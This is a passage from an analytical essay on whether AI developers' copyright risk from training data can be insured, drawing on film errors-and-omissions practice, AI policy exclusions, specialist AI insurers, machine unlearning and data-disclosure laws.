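The same reasoning does not justify a surcharge when one ruling decides all the claims. If the chance of a bad ruling is either 0.2% or 1.8%, and the two are equally likely, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying all thousand companies, just as it would if the chance were known to be 1%. But Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, found that actuaries advising a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty suggested considerably higher prices when the odds of failure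 were vague. When failures were perfectly correlated, this contradicted expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk.

An AI insurer with the same habit would charge for correlation and again for ambiguity. It might still have a good reason to do so. Unlike the underwriter, the developer knows what it downloaded, so the developers most eager to buy at an average price may be those with the worst records. Insurers call this adverse selection, and evidence about the data's sources could reduce it.

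Ambiguity can have effects other than very high prices. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* partly blames it for the collapse of private pollution insurance and for the arrangements under which American insurers and the government share the risk of floods and nuclear accidents.

### What the loss record shows

Better data would reduce the ambiguity. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, October 2026) reported on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. The numbers match those in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Romanosky and Robinson published at RAND on September 16. They took their cases from two public databases.

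The 713 generative AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database. Hinton reports that 599 of them (84%) concern misinformation or deepfakes. The 249 generative AI lawsuits come from the Database of AI Litigation, and 150 of them (60%) allege intellectual property violations or improper training by developers. The two databases don't track the same events, so dividing the number of lawsuits by the number of incidents wouldn't show how often an incident leads to a lawsuit.

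The 150 lawsuits are the useful part for a copyright underwriter, and they show that most of the litigation is about training. An underwriter can't calculate a claim rate from them without knowing how many developers could have been sued, and they don't show what anyone paid. The rate hardly matters for the largest developers, since copyright owners have already sued them. A new policy will normally exclude lawsuits that the buyer knows about, so those developers can insure only against later ones.

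Companies that merely use AI barely appear in the data, according to Sellers. They may be good risks, or their losses may be recorded under other categories. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses ranked AI second among their risks in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but that AI isn't among the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims data. Allianz thinks many AI losses are recorded as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims. This is plausible because few insurers have a code for AI in their claims systems, though Allianz has its own AI claims center, which would presumably benefit if the explanation were true.

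*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes adding near misses and public reports to claims and litigation data. The added data should help insurers price frequent, small failures, but it can't do much to help them price copyright claims over AI training, where the main unknown is how a few judges will rule.

### What ordinary policies now exclude

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether insurers had to pay for losses involving it. The insurance trade calls this "silent AI", after the similar "silent cyber" of earlier decades. RAND found that leaving AI unmentioned is still the most common approach, but some insurers have now written exclusions for it.

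The best-known AI exclusions come from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance, the basic policy that most businesses carry. According to Lyons, form CG 40 47 removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms, but RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions.

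The ISO exclusion matters less for copyright than its publicity suggests, because a standard general liability policy covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's own advertising. A furniture shop that puts an AI-generated picture in its catalog could lose cover for a photographer's claim, but a developer that copied the photograph to train a model probably had no cover under this policy even before the exclusion.

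The exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley filed in late 2025 goes much further. It applies to professional and directors' liability policies, which a developer might otherwise turn to for cover. Hinton reports that it extends to the use, development and deployment of AI, the content AI generates, and what a company says about AI. Leung and colleagues count 39 of their 55 risks as excluded under Berkley's form and only three under ISO's, but they read ISO's wording narrowly and expect insurers to apply it more broadly.

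Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions. Permission to use an exclusion doesn't show that an insurer has added it to its policies. Still, AIG insured Byron Hurt's film in 2007 on the strength of a fair use letter, and it could see every clip in the film.

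### How the largest developers pay

OpenAI has bought some insurance for AI risks, but people familiar with the policy disagree about how much. Dey reported for Reuters in October 2025 that the coverage was up to $300 million, citing a *Financial Times* story that Reuters could not verify. Another of the newspaper's sources said the amount was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that it fell far short of the potential claims. Even $300 million would not cover the statutory minimum damages for a list as long as Anthropic's, because it comes to only $622 for each of the 482,460 works.

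The story doesn't say whether the policy covers copyright claims over AI training. "Emerging AI risks" could just as easily mean injuries to users or bad advice.

According to Dey, OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money and has discussed forming a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can buy reinsurance and requires its parent to set money aside regularly. But unless the captive passes some of the risk to an outside insurer, the developer's shareholders still bear the loss. Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that the insurance industry lacks "enough capacity" for model providers.

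Insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has given its customers indemnities with no upper limit, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. If those customers lost many similar cases, Anthropic would bear the losses. Its prospectus warns that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for large AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. That warning is about catastrophes in general rather than copyright, and companies going public have a strong incentive to list every risk they can think of.

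Courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*. An insurer that covered Anthropic would face the same legal uncertainty as the company's investors, but would earn only its premium if the answer were favorable, while the investors would share in the profits.

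### Policies that cover AI by name

A small insurance market has developed alongside the exclusions, mostly for companies that use AI or sell products built on it. The table separates claims over copying works to train a model from claims over the model's output. It is based on public descriptions, and actual policy wording could be narrower.

| Insurer or agency | Main purpose | Claims over training | Claims over outputs |
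| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testudo | Companies that deploy generative AI | Not its stated purpose | Yes, including copyright suits |
| Armilla | Errors by AI systems, up to $25 million | Not mentioned | Yes for errors such as false statements; copyright depends on the wording |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, up to $50 million | Not mentioned | Yes for agents' failures; copyright depends on the wording |
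| Munich Re | Performance guarantees and wider AI cover | Unclear; developers can buy cover for intellectual property violations | Yes |
| CFC and Tokio Marine Kiln | Defense against intellectual property claims | Depends on the wording | Yes, if the AI extension applies |
| AXA XL | Businesses developing their own AI applications | Yes, for violating rights to use training data | Not the focus |

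Testudo, an agency backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began underwriting in January 2026. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), it insures companies that deploy generative AI, and its coverage includes copyright suits. A typical case is a clothing company that prints an AI-generated design on a shirt. The article also cites a 978% rise in US generative AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, from a report that Testudo helped produce. There were very few such lawsuits in 2021, so the percentage is a poor guide to how likely any one company is to face one.

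Leung and colleagues list dollar limits only for Armilla ($25 million) and AIUC ($50 million). At the statutory minimum for damages, those limits would pay for about 33,000 and 67,000 works, respectively. Either may be plenty for a software company with one infringing output, but it would be far too low for a developer that trained on several million books, even if the policy covered training.

Munich Re's best-known AI product, aiSure, has existed since 2018. It insures a developer's promise that a model will perform to a stated standard, such as detecting a certain share of fraudulent payments. If the model falls short, Munich Re pays what the developer owes its customers. A model trained on pirated books can still meet that standard. RAND describes Munich Re's wider cover as including intellectual property violations by developers, but a developer would still need to ask whether that covers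 copying works for training or only infringing outputs.

The AXA XL cover comes closest to film E&O for a dataset. It was introduced in October 2024 as an addition to a cyber policy, and it expressly includes infringement of usage rights in training data. It seems to suit customers such as a bank that trains a model on a licensed archive and later learns that the seller didn't own it. Public descriptions don't indicate that AXA XL would offer the same terms to a developer training on the open web.

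Leung and colleagues counted nine of the 26 products as covering intellectual property infringement, making it one of the two most widely covered risks. They call this count an upper bound because they relied on insurers' public descriptions without seeing the contracts. They also think infringement meets the usual tests of insurability, partly because losses tend to be independent from one deployment to the next. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a customer whose app produces one infringing picture, but not for a training run, where a single ruling can apply to every book in the data.

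### Is this only an early stage?

The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about whether AI risks can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and that policies written for AI will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began as a few small products, and Americans now spend $16.6 billion a year on it.

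*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more pessimistic. It cites a 2025 report in which the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three and was under strain on five more.

The two sides are partly describing different risks. Cyber insurers learned from thousands of separate attacks on companies of every size, and insurers of AI users could learn from mistakes in the same way. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) also compares AI with cyber, but predicts that AI will be harder to insure because it is more complex and changes faster. For outputs, I find Abraham and Sharkey's prediction convincing. For training by the largest developers, more experience may not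 help much, because there are few such companies, the claims are huge, and the next big ruling could make the earlier ones a poor guide. A clear Supreme Court decision would probably lower the price more than ten years of claims data.

### Do better records lower the price?

Film insurers charge more for a film with more unlicensed material, and one might expect AI insurers to charge more for poorly documented data.

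Insurers that cover technology companies commonly ask whether an applicant trains its own models, where the data came from, whether the applicant has licenses or relies on scraping, and what indemnities its suppliers have given. Specialists in AI coverage publicize other checks. Armilla requires an assessment of the model, and AIUC links its policy to an audit of the AI system. Testing how often a chatbot invents facts doesn't show who owned the books it was trained on. Leung and colleagues list "lack of provenance" as a separate risk and find that the new AI policies mostly don't address it.

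Insurers may give a discount for good records, but it is hard for outsiders to tell, and these sources don't show how large any discount is. Ordinary American insurers have to file many of their policy forms and rates with state regulators, but RAND found no standalone AI policy among those filings. The specialist products are mostly sold through Lloyd's and similar markets, where underwriters can quote prices privately. Leung and colleagues mapped what insurers say they cover, but not what they charge.

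The earlier example suggests that the most valuable records would be those that limit the size of a possible loss. The developer in that example faced a 10% chance of losing $300 million and a premium of $131 million. If better licenses cut the chance to 1% but left the size of the possible loss unchanged, the expected loss would fall from $30 million to $3 million. The premium would fall only to $108 million, because the insurer must still be ready to pay $300 million.

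Another developer keeps the 10% chance but can show that no more than 1,000 works in its dataset lack a license. Even at $30,000 each, it would owe $30 million. Its expected loss is also $3 million, but its premium is about $13 million, an eighth of the first developer's. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that the insurer has no other policies. This developer should still pay less in a real market, though, because capping the worst loss frees much more capital than making that loss slightly less likely.

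An underwriter would therefore want to know how many works are undocumented, as well as what share of suppliers have good contracts. A developer that finds undocumented works before training can remove or license them, then ask for a smaller policy. But the count can be too low if suppliers' documents are wrong. If one large supplier sold 10,000 works it didn't own, the true count would be 11,000 instead of 1,000, and at $30,000 a work the possible loss would be $330 million instead of $30 million.

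## Does the film model carry over to training data?

Film producers keep good records because distributors won't take a film without insurance, and insurers ask about the records. Anyone who wants AI developers to work the same way has to accept five premises:

1. A developer can find the owners of its data for less than the data is worth.
2. A developer can cure a defect that it discovers after training.
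3. Insurers can price and bear the risk that remains.
4. Somebody downstream refuses a dataset or model without proof of rights.
5. Insurers' demands lead to real checking and not just to more forms.

The argument depends on the first, third and fourth. If the first fails, there is nothing to license; if the third fails, there is no policy to buy; and if the fourth fails, there is no reason to buy one. If the second fails, each mistake costs more, but an insurer can allow for that in the premium. If the fifth fails, insurance may still pay owners, but it won't improve anyone's records.

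### Finding owners for less than the data is worth

A producer can spend thousands of dollars tracing the rights in one novel because the film can't be made without it. A developer hardly ever needs a particular work, and most works in a large dataset are worth very little to it. In the Anthropic settlement, finding and notifying owners cost about $31 per book. If a developer would pay up to $2.10 for a one-minute video clip and the owner accepts $2, the developer gains ten cents, so a $31 search is worthwhile only if the same owner can supply at least 310 clips. A film archive can easily supply that many, but someone who posted four holiday videos can't.

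The developer can reply that it will leave those four videos out. The film can't be made without the novel, but leaving out the holiday videos makes the dataset only slightly smaller. The premise therefore has to hold only for enough works to train a useful model.

*Copyright and AI training data* (Buick, 2025) doubts that developers could build cutting-edge models from openly licensed material alone, and points out that a model trained only on works whose copyright has expired would be far out of date. A few months later, researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, which was then two years old. A two-year lag is a serious commercial handicap, though a developer could narrow it by buying publishers' catalogs. Nobody has yet shown that this would produce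 a model as good as the current leading models.

Owners who never answer remain a problem. The Nordic countries partly solve this with extended collective licensing, which lets a society that represents many owners also license the works of owners who haven't joined, unless they opt out. This could work for training, but it differs from film's model because the society sells permission without tracing each title and looks for the owners afterwards, when it has money to distribute.

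### Curing a defect after training

If the studio's thirty-second clip turns out to belong to someone else, an editor can cut it and leave the rest of the film intact. A developer can't remove a work from a trained model in the same way, because training mixes what the model learns from every source into one set of weights.

Removing data from a trained model is called machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for a strict standard. After the removal, the model should be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the removed data. They say that large models can rarely meet this standard exactly, and that many methods presented as unlearning only stop the model from giving certain answers.

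Retraining without F meets the standard by definition, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques, calls it impractical for large language models because training can take months. Retraining is much more practical if the defective data was used only in fine-tuning, since the developer can return to the version of the model from before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage.

A developer can also prepare for removals by splitting the data into parts, training a separate small model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, a defect in one part requires repeating only 5% of the training. But if 40 defective works are scattered at random, they will affect about 17 of the 20 parts, so the developer should group the data by supplier. The bigger drawback is that no single model learns from all the data.

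Most research concerns changes to a model after ordinary training. Training normally adjusts the weights to make the text in the dataset more likely. One common method, gradient ascent, adjusts them to make the text the developer wants to remove less likely. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, tried this on single Wikipedia articles and found that the model lost related knowledge from other articles about as fast as it lost the target. The removal was also easy to reverse. In a test on the Harry Potter books, fewer than ten further training steps brought the material back.

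Ghosal and colleagues' method builds removal into the model from the start. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are active for every document, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each source activates its own set of 100 from that pool. General knowledge, which many sources reinforce, is stored in the shared neurons, while a detail found in only one source is stored mostly in that source's set. To remove the source, the developer stops activating its set. The researchers trained a model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, on about six million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a source. When they removed an article this way, the model mostly lost the facts found only there and kept the facts that other articles shared, much as a retrained model did.

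This is the strongest support for the second premise, but the method has limits that matter for copyright. It requires a provenance record, because the developer has to know the source of every document during training. If a pirated passage came from ten websites that the developer labeled as ten sources, the shared neurons might learn it, and switching off one website's neurons wouldn't remove it. Switching off neurons also leaves the information in the weights. A developer can permanently delete a source's 100 neurons, but other sources use some of the same ones. If the sets are random, deleting 55 articles this way would destroy about half the pool. A developer couldn't handle thousands of takedowns this way, but could label each supplier as a single source and delete one bad supplier's neurons.

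Tests of removal can also check for the wrong thing. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) warns that most of them check for word-for-word copying, while a model may still reproduce a novel's protected characters because it learned them from fan fiction. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's mathematical solutions without permission, which may refuse to repeat them but still be better at mathematics because of them. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that a search index, a cache or an AI agent's memory can hold another copy, so a successful test on the model doesn't show that the material is gone from the product.

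A developer in 2026 therefore can't count on a technical cure for a large model that is already in use. But film producers often cure defects by buying the missing rights rather than cutting material from the film, as the producer in the earlier example did with the daughter's rights. A developer can buy a late license too, but the owner of a $2 clip could demand close to the cost of retraining if a court might otherwise order the developer to withdraw the model.

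Film contracts have contributors give up the right to an injunction, and training licenses could do the same. The waiver wouldn't bind a true owner who never signed, but such an owner may not get an injunction anyway. In the *Rear Window* case, the appeals court thought the owner should receive money and that blocking the film would be unjust, since much of its success came from Hitchcock and the cast. That reasoning seems even stronger when the owner's work is one clip among millions, but it is weaker when a developer took a publisher's whole catalog from a pirate library.

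### Insuring what remains

The risk that one ruling goes against every developer at once comes mostly from training without a license. If a developer licenses everything, the main remaining risk is that some supplier sold rights it didn't own. One supplier's false warranty doesn't invalidate another's contract, so those losses look much more like film losses.

Insuring training data differs from insuring a film in one way, which the policy wording has to settle. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, who discuss professional E&O cover, list aggregation (whether related losses count as one claim or many) among the problems that AI creates. Suppose a supplier had no right to license 10,000 photographs, and the developer owes the statutory minimum of $750 for each, or $7.5 million in total. Under a film policy with a $10,000 deductible and a limit of $1 million per claim, the insurer pays $1 million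 if this is a single claim. If each photograph is a separate claim, every loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

Exclusions could make even a good policy useless. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading into E&O policies as well as general liability. Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents policyholders, quotes one that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. A data seller that used a chatbot to caption properly licensed photographs might lose its cover under that wording. Haynes Boone adds that such clauses are negotiable, and a seller can use a good rights file to support its case.

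### Who would refuse a model without proof?

Film and music companies ought to be the most demanding customers for AI tools, because they already understand chain of title. They now encounter generative AI as a source of footage, images and songs for their productions.

Netflix expects its production partners to declare any planned use of generative AI. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists five conditions, and a partner who can't confirm all of them has to ask for guidance. For example, the output must not recreate copyrighted material, the tool must not train on the production's data, and anything it generates must be temporary. Some uses, such as generating a main character, always need written approval. None of the five conditions concerns the works that the tool's developer used for training.

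Major studios go further. Luminate's *Why Gen AI in Content Production Poses Legal Risks to Studios* (2025) reports that their lawyers examine training data, among other things, before approving a tool, and that even studios with high hopes for AI restrict it mostly to early planning and modifying existing footage. Scott Mann, whose company Flawless sells AI tools to filmmakers, told Luminate that studios can't sell generated footage because "they don't have a clear chain of title with all required licenses". Training a model only on licensed data may not solve this, because an actor who agreed to appear in one film hasn't necessarily agreed to help generate a scene in another, and model developers seldom reveal what their training licenses allow.

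The Producers Guild of America gives its members similar advice in its slides *AI in the Fine Print* (2025). The first of the slides' ten questions is whether the provider licensed its training datasets. The slides also list common exceptions to providers' indemnities, including claims that arise from the user's prompts. Read broadly, that exception would leave very little covered, since almost every output begins with a prompt.

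Producers are used to visual effects companies that warrant their work, promise an indemnity and carry insurance. Loeb & Loeb's *AI in Content Creation* (2026) contrasts this with standard terms for AI tools, under which the provider promises almost nothing, the customer indemnifies the provider, and the provider's liability, if any, may be capped at the fees paid. The law firm says many providers will negotiate with large customers. An independent filmmaker with a monthly subscription probably has to accept the standard terms.

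Music supervisors, who choose and license songs for films and television, have a harder job because they may not know that a track is synthetic. Chris Castle, a lawyer who writes in support of artists, argues in Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) that many such tracks arrive under aliases or through production libraries with little information about where they came from. A supervisor can clear a sample of an old record by finding the owners of the song and the recording, but when a track comes from a generator such as Suno or Udio, nobody outside the company can say which recordings contributed to it. Castle treats the training as theft, which is a disputed legal conclusion, but supervisors have the same difficulty tracing the recordings whether or not he is right.

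Venable (2026) makes a related point about streaming services. A summary of a model's training data doesn't show how someone made a particular track, and an "AI-generated" label doesn't prove that the singer whose voice the track imitates agreed. The service needs records for both the model's training data and the finished track.

E&O insurers ask mainly whether a production used AI. gen-ai.news' *You Don't Have to Use AI in Your Film* (2026) summarizes an article by a producer who also sells software for tracking AI use. The producer reports that underwriters have begun to ask whether AI tools were used on the footage, score or script. Philadelphia Indemnity asks in an application whether a business uses generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The Mise En Scène Company's *Human Provenance in Film* proposes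 a declaration that would accompany a film's chain of title, but its three categories (no AI, assistive AI and generative AI) also describe only how the filmmakers used the tools.

Insurers seem to have softened towards AI-generated material. Ros Breese, an underwriter at Tokio Marine HCC, said in an interview from around 2024 that clearing rights from writers and other contributors was "not possible with generative AI" (Snape, in *Generative AI presents E&O risks for media and entertainment firms*). Breese expected insurers eventually to treat AI-generated material like other content, provided they could trace the original owners. In July 2026, the insurer CFC (2026) confirmed that its media policy can still cover infringement and defamation when AI helped to make the content. Its announcement includes no requirement to trace the original owners. In August, Gilmartin, who handles business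 affairs for a trade body of commercial producers, called AI-related E&O cover "largely untested" because copyright owners had mostly sued AI platforms rather than the productions that used them.

The two questions differ for a good legal reason. A distributor that releases an infringing film infringes copyright itself, so it needs to see the producer's documents. A studio that uses a generated picture of a forest probably hasn't infringed if the picture doesn't resemble anyone's protected work, however the developer trained the tool. The studio therefore has reason to inspect the picture carefully, but much less reason to pay for an inspection of the training data.

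The fourth premise is stronger for buyers who take on the training risk themselves. A developer that buys a dataset makes new copies of everything in it, and a company that acquires a developer usually takes on its lawsuits too. Reed Smith's *The key features of AI licensing* reports, without giving numbers, that buyers have renegotiated prices or abandoned acquisitions because of uncertain data rights. These buyers resemble film distributors far more than ordinary chatbot users do.

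### Do insurers make anyone check?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimistic case that insurers can reduce harm in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). An insurer pays when its customers cause harm, so it has a reason to make them more careful. It sees losses from many customers and can learn which precautions work. It can charge careless customers more, refuse to insure them or make a precaution a condition of cover. Competition also discourages pointless demands, because customers can switch insurers.

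Cyber insurance provides some support. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers began refusing to cover businesses that didn't use multifactor authentication, the second login step that sends a code to a phone. In 2022 Travelers went to court to rescind the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multifactor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers had found the company used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

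Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more skeptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to reduce risk. If an insurer pays to discover a useful precaution, its competitors may copy it. The insurer can protect itself more cheaply by excluding a risk or limiting what it will pay. Abraham is also one of the two scholars who predicted that AI would be insurable. The two views are compatible because an insurer can cover a risk without reducing it.

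Policy limits are a particular weakness for training data, because an insurer gains nothing when better records reduce a loss that still exceeds its limit. Suppose better records would reduce a developer's worst loss from $1.5 billion to $500 million. An insurer with a $300 million policy would pay $300 million in both cases. The developer and the copyright owners have far more at stake than the insurer.

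The skeptics seem to be at least partly right, since a film insurer may never read the producer's contracts. But an AI policy is large enough to pay for a better check. A film insurer that expects to lose $1,300 on a policy can't spend $60,000 sampling documents. The developer in the earlier example has an expected loss of $30 million, so the same sample would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.2%.

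The rule that lets an insurer rescind a policy after a false answer also works less well here. A developer usually answers to the best of its knowledge, so the less it knows, the easier it is to answer truthfully. Buick cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found many companies keep no internal records of their training data, for fear that someone will use the records against them in court. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that has no records, just as cyber insurers refused businesses without the second login step. Insurers do not seem close to doing this. Sellers, in *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, reports that British cyber insurers have no standard question even about AI use, which is a much simpler matter than the origin of training data.

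### What licensing does to fair use, and to small firms

Apart from price, a developer might refuse to license because licensing can expand copyright without any change in legislation, a problem that law professor James Gibson described in 2007. Cautious companies pay for licenses they may not need, partly because their insurers insist. Courts then see a market for those licenses and count the lost fees as harm when someone doesn't pay, which gives the next company even more reason to buy a license.

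American courts have given this worry some support. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because companies could by then buy permission through a licensing center. The U.S. Copyright Office said similarly in 2025 that where licenses are available to meet AI developers' needs, unlicensed training will be harder to defend under the fourth fair use factor. But both San Francisco judges refused to count lost training fees as market harm, so the question isn't settled.

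Refusing to buy licenses may no longer protect developers from this problem. Reddit, HarperCollins and others have already sold training rights, and a court can consider that market even if the defendant has bought nothing. Film clearance also doesn't require a license for everything. A documentary maker can license the music, rely on fair use for a news clip and keep a record of a lawyer's reasons for each choice. A developer could do the same for each source of data, which would at least show a court that it bought some licenses for convenience or better access rather than because it thought the law required them.

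The other worry is the cost of clearance. Buick thinks that recording even the title and author of each work could drive out smaller developers, and that the largest developers could sign preferential deals for the best collections. A $15 million clearance bill would take up 15% of a $100 million budget but only 0.15% of a $10 billion one.

But legal uncertainty is also expensive for small firms. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and then went public, whereas Ross Intelligence closed in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Insurance can suit small companies, as it does in film, where the typical producer is a temporary business with one product. Small developers could share the expense of clearing a dataset by licensing it from the same seller. This would help only if large developers hadn't already bought exclusive rights, so exclusive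 licenses deserve more attention from competition authorities than they would in film.

### Disclosure laws as an alternative

Lawmakers can require developers to describe their training data even if no buyer or insurer asks. Matulionyte explains in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that copyright owners want this because they can't sue over a use, or offer a license for it, without knowing that it happened. The table compares two laws in force with two American bills. TRAIN stands for Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks, and CLEAR for Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting.

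| Measure | Status | What the developer would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU training-data summary | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Older models have until August 2027 | Main public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, and general information about licensed and user data |
| California's AB 2013 | In force since January 1, 2026. The developer xAI has challenged it in court | A high-level summary of sources, including whether the data contains copyrighted works and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
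| TRAIN Act | Senate bill, reintroduced in July 2025 | Records that identify an owner's works, if the owner obtains a subpoena |
| CLEAR Act | Senate bill, introduced in February 2026 | A summary of the copyrighted works used, filed with the Copyright Office before release |

Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

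The EU summary lists the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. The photographer from the first example might find the stock agency's website there, but almost certainly not the fan's blog. Even if the agency appeared, the photographer couldn't tell whether the developer had taken this picture. California's summary would probably help even less, because a developer can say that its data includes copyrighted works without naming any.

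The TRAIN bill would let the photographer ask about their pictures. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could obtain a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. That would remove much of the advantage of keeping no records, something insurers have so far failed to do. The CLEAR bill would require the developer to list the works it used before anyone asked. For a web crawl, though, a useful list might be impossible to compile, since many pages don't name an author.

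Matulionyte finds that disclosing training data through public datasets, summaries or certificates raises some mix of expense, privacy and trade secret problems, and proposes flexible rules that can vary by dataset. A film producer's file avoids some of these problems because only the insurer, the distributor and their lawyers see it.

Disclosure and insurance also provide different information. A list of works shows what a developer used, but not whether the agency that sold a picture had the right to sell it. Buick argues that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, because it only helps owners enforce the rights the law already gives them. If a court decides that training is fair use, a photographer may learn which picture the developer copied and still have no claim. An insurer's file would show who had promised what, but the photographer would not normally see it. A country could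 sensibly require both, and most of the underlying records would be the same.

### Three datasets

The premises give different results for different kinds of data.

| Premise | Small licensed video dataset | Open collection of merged datasets | Web-scale crawl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding owners | Practical | Practical for some parts | Impractical for most pages |
| Curing defects | Fairly cheap, if used only for fine-tuning | The compiler can delete rows but can't recall copies | Expensive or incomplete |
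| Insurable risk | Probably | Only for a business that uses a checked part | Accidental errors, perhaps |
| A buyer who asks | Likely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Real checking | A lawyer can read every supplier's contract | No insurer is involved | Procedures only |

Suppose 25 production companies license 50,000 one-minute clips, cut from 2,500 videos, to a developer that wants to fine-tune a video generator. At $2 a minute, the clips cost $100,000. A lawyer who charges $2,000 to review each company's contract and releases adds $50,000. The review is expensive for a dataset of this size, but a single supplier without the necessary rights would probably cost more. If one company didn't own its 100 videos, and a court treated all the clips from one video as parts of one work, statutory damages would range from $75,000 to $3 million if the infringement wasn't willful. An errors and omissions policy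 with standard film limits could cover much of that. The developer could also remove the clips and repeat the fine-tuning.

The film model works almost unchanged here, but developers usually fine-tune a model that somebody else has already trained, often on scraped data. The 25 contracts don't cover that earlier training, so a studio or insurer that sees only the new dataset's file could wrongly think the rights to all of the model's training data had been cleared.

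The film model fails for a merged open collection mainly because nobody can demand proof of rights. The compiler gives the collection away and has no income to pay for insurance, and users can download it without asking for proof. The audits also show that correct license information is often missing or found only several sources back. The compiler can still document rights as film producers do, by recording a source and license for every row. A company could then extract the rows it can verify and might be able to insure its own use of them. A hosting platform could take the distributor's role and refuse uploads that lack a license text or a list of sources. This would cost little and prevent many careless mistakes, though an uploader could still claim to own something they had copied.

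A developer cannot realistically collect signed permissions for every work in a web-scale crawl. As with a documentary that relies on a fair use letter, most of the risk depends on how courts treat the unlicensed use. An insurer could still check whether the developer kept out known pirate sites, obeyed opt-outs where the law requires it, recorded the date and web address of each copy, and tested the model for long quotations. It could then sell a narrow policy against failures in these safeguards. The policy might pay if a software fault made the crawler miss a valid opt-out, for example, but exclude any claim that training itself needed a license.
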